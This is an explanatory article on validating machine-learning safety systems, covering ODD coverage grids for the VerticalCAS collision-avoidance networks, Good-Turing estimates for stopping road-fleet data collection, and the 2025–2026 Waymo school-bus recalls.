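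As one way to judge completeness, EASA suggests splitting each parameter's range into bins, which divides the ODD into boxes (hypercubes, if there are more than three parameters), and counting the data points in each box. For the takeoff model, bins of Mach 0.1 and 1,000 ft would produce 60 rectangles on the chart. If the applicant fixes the bin widths and the required number of points before collecting data, they can use the count to decide when to stop.

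According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA and Collins Aerospace had tried the idea only on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and had judged the result by eye. In April 2026, Stefani and colleagues turned the idea into an exhaustive numerical test and applied it to VerticalCAS.

### A system with five inputs

VerticalCAS advises a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents it as a notional, open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa, the international standard for large crewed aircraft. VerticalCAS issues one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not descend", "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" or "clear of conflict". It is designed to prevent near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 ft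 of each other vertically and 500 ft horizontally.

VerticalCAS does not process images. Its inputs are four measured or calculated numbers and the previous advisory, so the parameters of the ODD are also the inputs of the model. This is the most favourable case for counting cells. Stefani and colleagues use these ranges and bins:

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bin width | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
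| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine advisories | 9 | – | 1 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55,296,000 cells.

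### Reducing the grid

Stefani and colleagues propose five steps for developers: group related parameters, analyse how the remaining ones depend on each other, define constraints, choose the bins and count the filled cells. Grouping might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter, but VerticalCAS has so few parameters that this step is unnecessary. The bins should be narrower where a parameter is more important for safety, a property they call criticality. For this demonstration, they assumed constant criticality, so all bins of a parameter have the same width.

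They reduced the other aircraft's vertical rate to a single bin because that aircraft flew level in all their simulations. They did the same for the previous advisory, which helps the system avoid switching back and forth but does not describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 192,000 cells.

The first constraint removes cells in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. The greatest altitude difference that can still lead to a near midair collision is

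*h*ₘₐₓ(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ),

where τ is the time to closest approach. In ten seconds, an aircraft climbing at 3,200 ft/min gains 533 ft, so the limit is 633 ft. From about 26 seconds, the limit is the full 1,500 ft. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example because the lower one is descending.

| Stage | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
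|---|---|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two parameters reduced to one bin | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Altitude limit applied | 152,832 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Diverging encounters removed | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Applying the altitude limit to the centre of each cell gives 152,832, a figure the paper does not state, and half of that is exactly the published total. Dropping two parameters made the grid 288 times smaller, a much larger effect than the 60% reduction from the constraints, which Stefani and colleagues emphasise.

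The data came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. Coverage was low because the 1.97 million rows were concentrated in a few cells. The constraints lowered it further by removing 4,454 of the 6,455 filled cells. So many were removed probably because aircraft that follow a good advisory end up moving apart. The analysis also lists the 74,415 cells that are still empty, which developers can turn into new scenarios. They would need far fewer encounters than cells, because one simulated encounter passes through many cells as the time runs down.

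Checking each parameter separately would have missed most of these gaps. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) checked the same system this way, with somewhat different ranges, in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. The data filled 90% of the altitude bins, 64% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical rate and all of the time bins.

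Even in the well-filled altitude range, the data was not representative, because most altitude differences were below 500 ft and the assumed target distribution was much broader. Stefani and colleagues check the distribution before the combinations, because data added to correct the distribution also changes which combinations are present. But data added to fill empty cells changes the distribution again, so developers need to repeat both checks or weight the results by how often each cell occurs in operation.

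### Pairs instead of full combinations

Three parameters are few enough for a full grid, but ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, cells. Pairwise coverage needs far fewer tests, because it only requires every pair of values from two different parameters to appear in at least one test. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 combinations of values, giving 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 45 of them.

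| What the tests must include | Combinations | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every combination of three values | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every combination of ten values | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

In practice, pairwise coverage of ten parameters takes a few dozen tests. EASA expects applicants to evaluate a model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", but it does not specify how to divide each parameter into bins.

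Pairwise coverage includes every corner case made up of two unusual values, as long as each value has its own bin. If low sun on a steep runway is enough to make a detector fail, at least one test will contain that combination. If the failure also requires a wet surface, the plan may miss it, because forty tests can include at most 4,800 of the 15,000 combinations of three values. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, points out that this kind of testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors.

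Collision avoidance fits that assumption badly, because even with the other aircraft in level flight, a collision course depends on three parameters together. An aircraft that is 1,000 ft below another and climbing at 2,000 ft/min will reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds. Three harmless tests could cover every pair in this encounter:

- The aircraft is 1,000 ft below with 30 seconds left, but flying level.
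- It is 1,000 ft below and climbing at 2,000 ft/min, but has 60 seconds left and will be 1,000 ft above by then.
- It is climbing at 2,000 ft/min with 30 seconds left, but starts 1,500 ft below.

Developers could combine the two approaches by filling the full grid for altitude, own vertical rate and time, and using pairwise coverage to bring back the two parameters that Stefani and colleagues reduced to one bin. The original five parameters form more than 55 million cells but only 19,280 pairs of values.

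The guarantee also depends on how developers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes for models that answer questions about images. Five kinds of image disturbance, each at five strengths, give 25 image variants, and the same scheme for the question text gives 25 text variants. If each variant is treated as one value, 100% pairwise coverage requires testing all 625 combinations of image and text variants. If kind and strength are separate factors, 25 tests can reach 100% pairwise coverage but omit most of those combinations.

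### Where each category appears

Each boundary-based category corresponds directly to a set of cells. The numbers below are for the grid of 192,000 cells before applying the constraints. The first and last bins of each range count as extreme.

| Category | Place in the grid | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal data | 170,520 inner cells | Test for correct advisories |
| Edge cases | 20,728 cells with one extreme value | Test for correct advisories |
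| Feasible corner cases | Up to 752 cells with two or three extreme values | Test for correct advisories |
| Infeasible corner cases | Cells that constraints remove | Leave out of the coverage figure |
| Outliers | Additional cells beyond the limits | Test whether a monitor rejects them |
| Inliers | Counted in the wrong cell | Correct the data before counting |
| Singular points | Somewhere inside a cell or on its border | Add separate tests |
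| Out-of-distribution data | Often in cells without training data | Collect training data or use a fallback |
| Novelties | Counted in ordinary cells | Search for missing parameters |

A full grid also tests combinations that are edge or corner cases only under a definition based on rarity, and nobody needs to know how rare they are. This is an advantage over random sampling, but the criterion requires as much testing of a very improbable cell as of a common one. Stefani and colleagues would allow developers to filter out improbable combinations if the certification authority agrees.

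The main grid contains no outliers, so developers need a second grid to test the monitor. Adding one bin at each end of each of the three ranges would create 23,016 more cells. Existing data may fill some of them. In the follow-up study, the recorded times spanned a range nearly four times as wide as the permitted one and included moments after the aircraft had passed each other. Data outside the permitted range do not count towards coverage, but developers can use them to test whether a monitor detects that the system has left its domain.

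The grid cannot show novelties because it has no axis for a missing parameter. VerticalCAS, for example, has no input for the aircraft's maximum climb rate. After an engine failure, a pilot may be unable to follow an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, but the encounter still falls in an ordinary cell. If developers have already filled that cell with encounters involving aircraft with working engines, coverage stays at 100%. Narrower bins would not help because they do not add an axis.

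### What a filled cell can hide

In the VerticalCAS study, one data point fills a cell. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a filled cell shows only that developers have tested there, not that the model behaves correctly. Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks to reproduce a table of advisories, and the networks matched it 94.9% of the time. A developer could fill every cell by testing such networks at the centre of each one, and about one advisory in 20 might still differ from the table's. Some of these differences would be harmless, but the coverage figure does not separate them from the harmful ones. The number of examples a cell needs depends on the performance that developers have to demonstrate.

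The result also depends on the bin width. Wider bins make the same data look more complete, so developers should set the widths before they see the coverage. Even the fairly narrow bins in this study can contain very different encounters. With 60 seconds left and the other aircraft 1,105 ft above, a climb at 1,000 ft/min ends 105 ft below it, just outside the limit for a near midair collision. A climb at 1,100 ft/min ends 5 ft below it. Both climb rates are in the same bin, so a test of the harmless encounter would also count as covering the dangerous one.

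Halving all three bin widths would increase the number of cells from 76,416 to 611,328. Halving them only where the correct advisory changes, or where a small difference determines whether the aircraft collide, would add fewer cells. If 10% of the cells were split this way, the total would be about 130,000. Stefani and colleagues' method allows such uneven bins, although they have not tried them on VerticalCAS. With ten parameters, halving every width would multiply the number of cells by 1,024, so refining only some of them becomes essential.

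Narrower bins cannot remove variation caused by a parameter the grid leaves out. Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023) tested a camera-based aircraft detector with a simplified ODD of two parameters, relative altitude and the combined speed of both aircraft. Four log entries had values of exactly 100 ft and 400 knots, but the detector found the other aircraft in only one of them, which would have been enough to fill that cell of the grid. The other aircraft's position had changed between entries, so the missing parameter was probably distance or viewing angle.

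In VerticalCAS, the previous advisory could have a similar effect. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. If all nine share a single bin, developers can fill a cell by testing only one of them there.

### When constraints remove too much

Stefani and colleagues write that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination. This is doubtful, because most of the removed cells describe encounters that can happen. Aircraft often pass each other with 1,500 ft of vertical separation, and the system should then report "clear of conflict". Without those cells, the criterion no longer requires tests for unnecessary advisories, which could distract pilots or send them towards other traffic.

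Removing diverging encounters is riskier, because a wrong advisory can turn one into a collision. For example, an aircraft might be 150 ft below another and descending at 200 ft/min, eight seconds before they meet. If the model advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min and the pilot responds immediately, with the gentlest acceleration that VerticalCAS assumes, the two aircraft will be at almost exactly the same altitude when they meet. The second constraint removes this cell, even though an error by the model there would be especially dangerous.

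The altitude limit has two smaller problems. First, it assumes that the other aircraft flies level, but the stated ODD lets it climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min. Stefani and colleagues say that developers should add the two aircraft's rates in that case, which raises the limit at ten seconds from 633 to 1,167 ft. Second, the published cell count matches a calculation that removes a cell whenever its centre is beyond the limit, even if part of the cell is within it. One such cell includes the case of an aircraft that is 130 ft below another and climbing at 3,100 ft/min with 0.9 seconds left, which will pass within 84 ft of the other aircraft. Keeping every cell that is partly within the limit would add only 1,088 cells, or 1.4%.

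Developers could avoid the more serious errors by removing a cell only if no advisory, right or wrong, could lead to a collision from there. They would then keep many more cells, including most of the diverging encounters with plenty of time left. They could still use wider bins to test cells where the only possible error is an unnecessary advisory.

### Proof within a cell

Formal verification can establish what a network does across a whole cell of inputs rather than at a single test point. Julian and Kochenderfer divided the inputs into cells, with smaller ones where the aircraft are close together, and calculated which advisories the networks could give in each cell. They then traced all the ways an encounter could continue from there. They showed that this method can prove such networks safe within assumed limits on how sharply the aircraft manoeuvre. When they relaxed the limits far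 enough, the method could no longer rule out a near midair collision.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) proved that vertical collision-avoidance networks are safe for an unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, they found unsafe behaviour and listed all the regions where it occurs. Developers can use such a list to retrain the network or switch to a fallback in those regions. A proof is much stronger evidence than a filled grid cell because it covers the points between the tests. But it relies on the same parameters and assumptions as the grid, so it would not reveal that an aircraft with a failed engine cannot follow the advisory.

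These proofs are practical partly because the networks are small. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks each have three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units. For a runway detector, nobody can divide each pixel's range into bins and fill every combination. Developers can instead build a grid from parameters such as distance, sun angle and visibility, but each cell then contains a huge variety of images. Twenty parameters with five bins each would give about 95 trillion cells and might still not distinguish a runway from a river with two bridges.

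EASA accepts that it is impossible to codify every background an image might have. One of the additional methods it describes compresses each data point into two or three numbers and plots the results. Empty areas on the plot may reveal kinds of images missing from the data set. But the plot shows only the variation in the collected images, so a data set with no images of snow could fill it evenly and leave no visible gap.

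## Road fleets: stopping when new situations become rare

A grid works only if developers can list the parameters in advance, and nobody can write a complete list for a public road. A fleet operator can use a discovery criterion instead. The cars log what they encounter, engineers sort the logs into types of situation, and collection continues until the estimated risk from unseen types is acceptably small. New types appear quickly at first. Once the cars have encountered cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans many times, new types, such as a sofa in the fast lane, become rare.

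### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, uses two terms for the decision to release a vehicle. An acceptance criterion is a limit on tolerable risk, for example no more deaths per kilometre than human drivers cause. A validation target is a measurable value that developers use to argue that they meet the criterion, such as a distance driven without a certain failure.

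*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) goes through the standard's requirements clause by clause. The remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable if their probability complies with the validation targets, so developers need to know how often each one occurs. For unknown scenarios, developers must show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria. Both requirements take more than a count of scenarios, because the risk also depends on how probable each scenario is and how much harm it could do.

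Developers must also consider whether a triggering condition tends to coincide with situations in which it can cause harm. Suppose low sun makes a car brake unnecessarily once every 1,000 km. This is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is close behind. If a vehicle is close behind 10% of the time, regardless of the sun, the dangerous combination occurs once every 10,000 km. But low sun often coincides with the rush hour. If a vehicle is close behind in 40% of the braking events, the combination occurs once every 2,500 km.

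The standard leaves the choice of method largely to the developer. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the number of hazardous scenarios or their combined probability. The paper reviews 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concludes that the existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. It also notes that developers cannot cover the real world completely, yet they need to know how complete their scenarios are before they can calculate the remaining risk.

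### The mileage problem

The most direct validation target is a distance driven without a death. Kalisvaart reports that drivers in Germany covered 726 billion km in 2016 and 3,206 people died, or one death per 226 million km. Fatal crashes were slightly rarer than deaths, because some killed more than one person. If an automated fleet had the same death rate, its chance of driving *d* million km without a death would be e^(−*d*/226), which falls to 5% at about 678 million km. A fleet that drives this far without a death has shown, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the German rate.

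Less serious outcomes need much less driving:

| Outcome | Distance per case in Germany | Distance needed without a case |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 226 million km | 678 million km |
| Severe injury | 11 million km | 32 million km |
| Slight injury | 2.2 million km | 6.6 million km |
| Material damage | 0.3 million km | 1 million km |

A fleet has to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it has a 22% chance of covering 678 million km without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. A single death raises the required distance to about 1.07 billion km.

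The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote in October 2025 that the driving system of Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, Waymo would take four years to drive 678 million km.

That distance would also count as evidence only for the software version that drove it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, list software changes during a test campaign as a threat to the campaign's validity, along with driving mostly "easy" miles and avoiding the risky parts of the ODD. They expect that no company could afford to repeat the full road campaign before every update. At two million miles a week, a version that stays in service for 11 weeks collects 22 million miles, about 5% of the distance needed.

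Old logs remain useful after a software update. If a car once met a person in a dinosaur costume, that situation stays in the catalogue, and developers can replay it in simulation with the new software. But they cannot carry over the old evidence of how the car responds. The frequencies of situations may also change somewhat, because a car that brakes earlier or takes different routes gets into different situations.

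### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, uses the types that have appeared exactly once. If there are *f*₁ such types among *n* events, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about

*f*₁ / *n*.

If 120 types of event each appear exactly once in 10,000 recorded events, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 1.2%. An event picked at random from the 10,000 has a type missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of those 120, and the chance of that is exactly 120 in 10,000. The next event on the road should have about the same chance of being of a type not yet recorded.

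Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator also uses *f*₂, the number of types seen exactly twice, and gives a minimum for the number of unseen types:

*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂).

If 40 types have appeared twice, at least about 180 more have not yet been seen. Together these make up about 1.2% of events, so each would occur, on average, at most once in 15,000 events. The 95% interval for the 1.2% is about 0.9% to 1.5%.

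Seeing every type of situation is a poor target for deciding when a fleet can stop. The simplest model, the coupon collector's problem, assumes that all types are equally common. With 1,000 types, it takes about 7,500 events on average to see them all, including 1,000 to find the last one. Real situations differ enormously in frequency, and a type that occurs in one event in a million takes a million events on average to appear, however quickly the others do.

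To use the estimate as a stopping criterion, developers have to convert it into risk. If the cars log one event every 10 km, a 1.2% chance that an event is of a new type means one new type about every 830 km. If one new situation in 10,000 ended in a death, new types alone would cause one death every 8.3 million km, 27 times the German road death rate from all causes of one per 226 million km. To match the German rate, the chance would have to fall to about 0.04%, and that would leave no allowance for deaths in familiar situations. The assumption of one death in 10,000 new situations is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody can measure how a car handles situations it has not met.

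Developers can check the estimate by freezing the catalogue and collecting 10,000 fresh events. If every event fits an existing type, then at 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of events belong to types missing from the catalogue.

### What counts as a new situation

The estimate depends on how engineers define a type of situation, just as the rarity of the Tempe crossing depends on how they describe it. With narrower definitions, more types appear only once and the estimate rises, so engineers should settle the definitions before they count.

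Reichenbächer and colleagues want to derive the types from signals that ordinary production cars record. Their method assigns every nearby vehicle one lateral and one longitudinal action at each moment, such as changing lane or decelerating. A formula with six coefficients describes how the vehicle's position changes during the action. Software can search for a pattern, such as a car that cuts in and immediately brakes, and the recording car would have to transmit only a few numbers instead of the whole recording. Production cars could therefore supply data from far more kilometres than a test fleet. But the method describes only how vehicles move, so a mattress falling off a van would be visible only in the reactions of other drivers. The researchers had not yet determined how best to represent the joint probabilities of the parameters.

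Repeated sightings can make the estimated rate of new situations too low. If 50 robotaxis pass the same overturned lorry in one morning, the log contains 50 events of a type that may not occur again in the city for years. The type no longer counts as seen only once, although the fleet has met only one such lorry. Developers can avoid this by counting each overturned lorry, roadworks site or procession once.

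The estimate also applies only to driving like that in the sample. A log from a dry city with wide streets gives no information about trams or snow, so when the company expands to a city with both, it has to start a new count there.

### The heavy-tail objection

Koopman and Wagner doubt that developers can find enough of the unknown hazards. If the hazards have a "heavy tail", meaning that a large share of the total risk comes from very many very rare ones, finding enough of them before deployment may be economically infeasible. Two invented fleets with the same total risk show why:

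| | Few frequent hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each hazard occurs once every | 1 million km | 10 billion km |
| Some hazard occurs once every | 100,000 km | 100,000 km |
| Encounters in 10 million km | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different hazards found | 10 | About 100 |
| Risk removed by fixing them all | Practically 100% | 0.1% |

After 10 million km, the first developer has nearly finished. The second has fixed ten times as many hazards, but its car is almost as dangerous as before. Halving that car's risk would take about 7 billion km.

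The Good-Turing estimate does distinguish the two fleets. In the second, almost every hazard has appeared only once, so the next one will almost certainly be new. The objection is therefore that a developer using a discovery criterion might never be able to stop, not that the criterion would give the wrong answer.

Koopman and Wagner illustrate the problem with a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data, uses it to simulate 10 billion miles, and drives another 10 million miles to check the results. An event that occurs once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being missing from the road data and a 90% chance of being missing from the final test. Simulating more miles does not help unless someone thinks of the missing event. If there are 100 such events, a deployed fleet will encounter one every million miles on average.

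This matters even when the exact distribution is unknown. A developer with a few million kilometres of driving data cannot tell whether an event seen once happens every million kilometres or every billion. Frequency also does not indicate severity, since a new type of situation might be an unusual hat or a child lying in the road.

### Weighting, searching and monitoring

Developers can address the last point by weighting each type by the harm it could do. The reasoning behind Good-Turing still applies, so they add up the weights of the types seen exactly once and divide by the number of events. Suppose that 110 of the 120 types seen once are harmless and have a weight of 0, nine could dent a bumper and have a weight of 1, and one could kill and has a weight of 100. The estimate is then 109/10,000, or 0.0109 per event. This is closer to a measure of risk, but 92% of it comes from one event.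 If the fleet had not encountered that event, the estimate would have been about 12 times lower.

Searching for hazards can find them faster than waiting for them. ISO 21448 suggests varying the parameters of scenarios, either systematically or at random. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, look instead for failures that the known triggering conditions do not explain. They tried the method on about 20,000 labelled records, mostly from European motorways, and a neural network that detects objects with lidar:

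1. Experts list the conditions that they expect to make the network miss an object, such as another object blocking the view.
2. Software learns from the training data how often the network misses objects under each combination of conditions.
3. A statistical test picks out scenes in new data whose results are improbable under this model.
4. Experts examine those scenes for a condition that is missing from the list. Heavy traffic might be one.
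5. They add the condition and check whether fewer scenes remain unexplained.

One scene the experts examined contained cars loaded on a trailer, which a list of road users could easily omit. The scene also contained labelling errors, so an unexplained miss does not always indicate a new hazard. With this method, the experts examine only a small part of the data, but they can find only conditions that somebody has recorded and labelled. If there are 100,000 rare hazards, the method helps most when one change can fix many of them because they share a cause, such as objects on trailers.

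Developers commonly aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Wagner think developers usually cannot show this with high confidence before deployment, and propose basing the decision to deploy on a "positive trust balance" instead. The developer needs a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough, based on as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable. It also needs rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and feedback from operation, which has to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

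That requires signals that are more frequent than deaths. If there were 1,000 near misses for every death, a fleet with the German death rate and Waymo's 2025 mileage would have about 14 near misses a week but only one death every 70 weeks. If near misses doubled, the change would be noticeable within a few weeks. However, the ratio may differ between hazards, and a car that never detects a person may also fail to log the near miss.

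ISO 21448 also requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release. Positive trust balance goes further by making the monitoring part of the case for deployment, which exposes the public to a risk that the developer has not yet measured well. Koopman and Wagner therefore say that developers must not lower the initial safety goals on the assumption that later updates will fix bugs, and they expect developers to respond to every incident, including near misses. The approach depends on the developer's ability to notice and correct problems.

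### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in 2025 and 2026. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the software began to treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way. The car then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

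Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first event that the company attributes to this fault. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. That month, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed close to students getting off the bus, and turned left around the front of it.

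NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and, given Waymo's mileage, judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The first cars received it 44 days after the first known event.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer counted five violations after Waymo announced the fix on 5 November, though some of those cars may not have received the fix yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while school buses were running. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

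Waymo agreed to a recall but not to a suspension. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The filing lists 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions.

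### Data collection and what happened next

By early December 2025, the Austin district had documented 19 violations and offered Waymo its buses and a car park for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Waymo told The Independent that the tests were meant to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". The district's transport director said there were "another two or three violations" after the tests.

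An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why more images of buses might not be enough. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a clear morning and a dry road. A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

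The district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. By mid-January it had counted 24 in total, while Education Week (2026) reports that 23 incidents led the NTSB to open its investigation on 23 January. In March, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that no child had been struck in these incidents. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating that crash separately.

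On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The article mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure is the same as in early December 2025, so it may be out of date.

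Waymo's record seems to have improved since then. The company says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). At the autumn 2025 rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since. A citation requires a camera or a police officer, so some violations may have gone unrecorded, but that was also true in 2025. The improvement came months after the recall, and the public record does not show which change produced it.

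### Known but unresolved

A discovery criterion would not have caught this problem. Stopped school buses are common, and Waymo had programmed its cars to respond to them. They would have appeared many times in a log of situation types and added nothing to the Good-Turing estimate. Even with a complete catalogue, the fault would still have appeared, because it came from a change in the software, not a new situation on the road. To catch it, developers need to test every release on known situations, including the whole encounter with a stopped school bus until the bus drives away.

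The type "stopped school bus" also covers several different problems. The recall filing describes cars that slowed or stopped and then drove on too early. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that this cannot explain every case, because many videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. In January, the car stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Correcting one of these faults leaves the others in place, and a log that groups them under one heading makes it hard to see which remain.

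A short test cannot show that such a problem is solved. If Waymo's two cars had encountered the district's stopped buses 200 times in those four hours without an error, this would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.5%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a week could commit 15 violations in that time. The session was meant to collect data, which helps find a fault, but confirming the repair takes thousands of encounters with the final software.

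Koopman argues that after the first incidents Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its ODD until it could prove that the cars handled them. The district publishes its stops and times, so the company could have avoided many of these buses, but not all. A car that meets one unexpectedly still needs a safe response, and a simple one is to stay stopped until the bus leaves. This might sometimes hold up traffic or the bus itself, which the feature behind the original fault was designed to prevent, but a delay matters much less than the risk to a child.

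### Fleet averages and single situations

Waymo answered the criticism partly with its overall record, telling The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. That would be a large benefit, but the cars could still behave poorly around school buses, because encounters with them make up a tiny part of driving. Koopman's stricter criterion requires a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. He also points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles with other software versions.

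For school buses, he estimates a rate of 12% in Austin, from 24 violations by about 200 cars, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. This comparison exaggerates the difference because robotaxis drive more. Some 3,000 cars driving two million miles a week average about 34,000 miles a year each, perhaps three times as much as a private car. Per mile, the gap would be about fourfold. The fairest measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

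At its October 2025 pace, the fleet would have driven more than 240 million miles (about 390 million km) by the end of November 2026. The fleet has grown since October 2025, so the true figure is probably higher. Claims Journal also carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. With that many vehicles and the same mileage per car, an event that occurs once every 100 million miles would happen about every eight weeks, compared with once a year in 2025.

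*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Some had driven into closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Both situations are familiar to road engineers, and the second resembles the school-bus fault, in which a car stops correctly and then moves off too soon.
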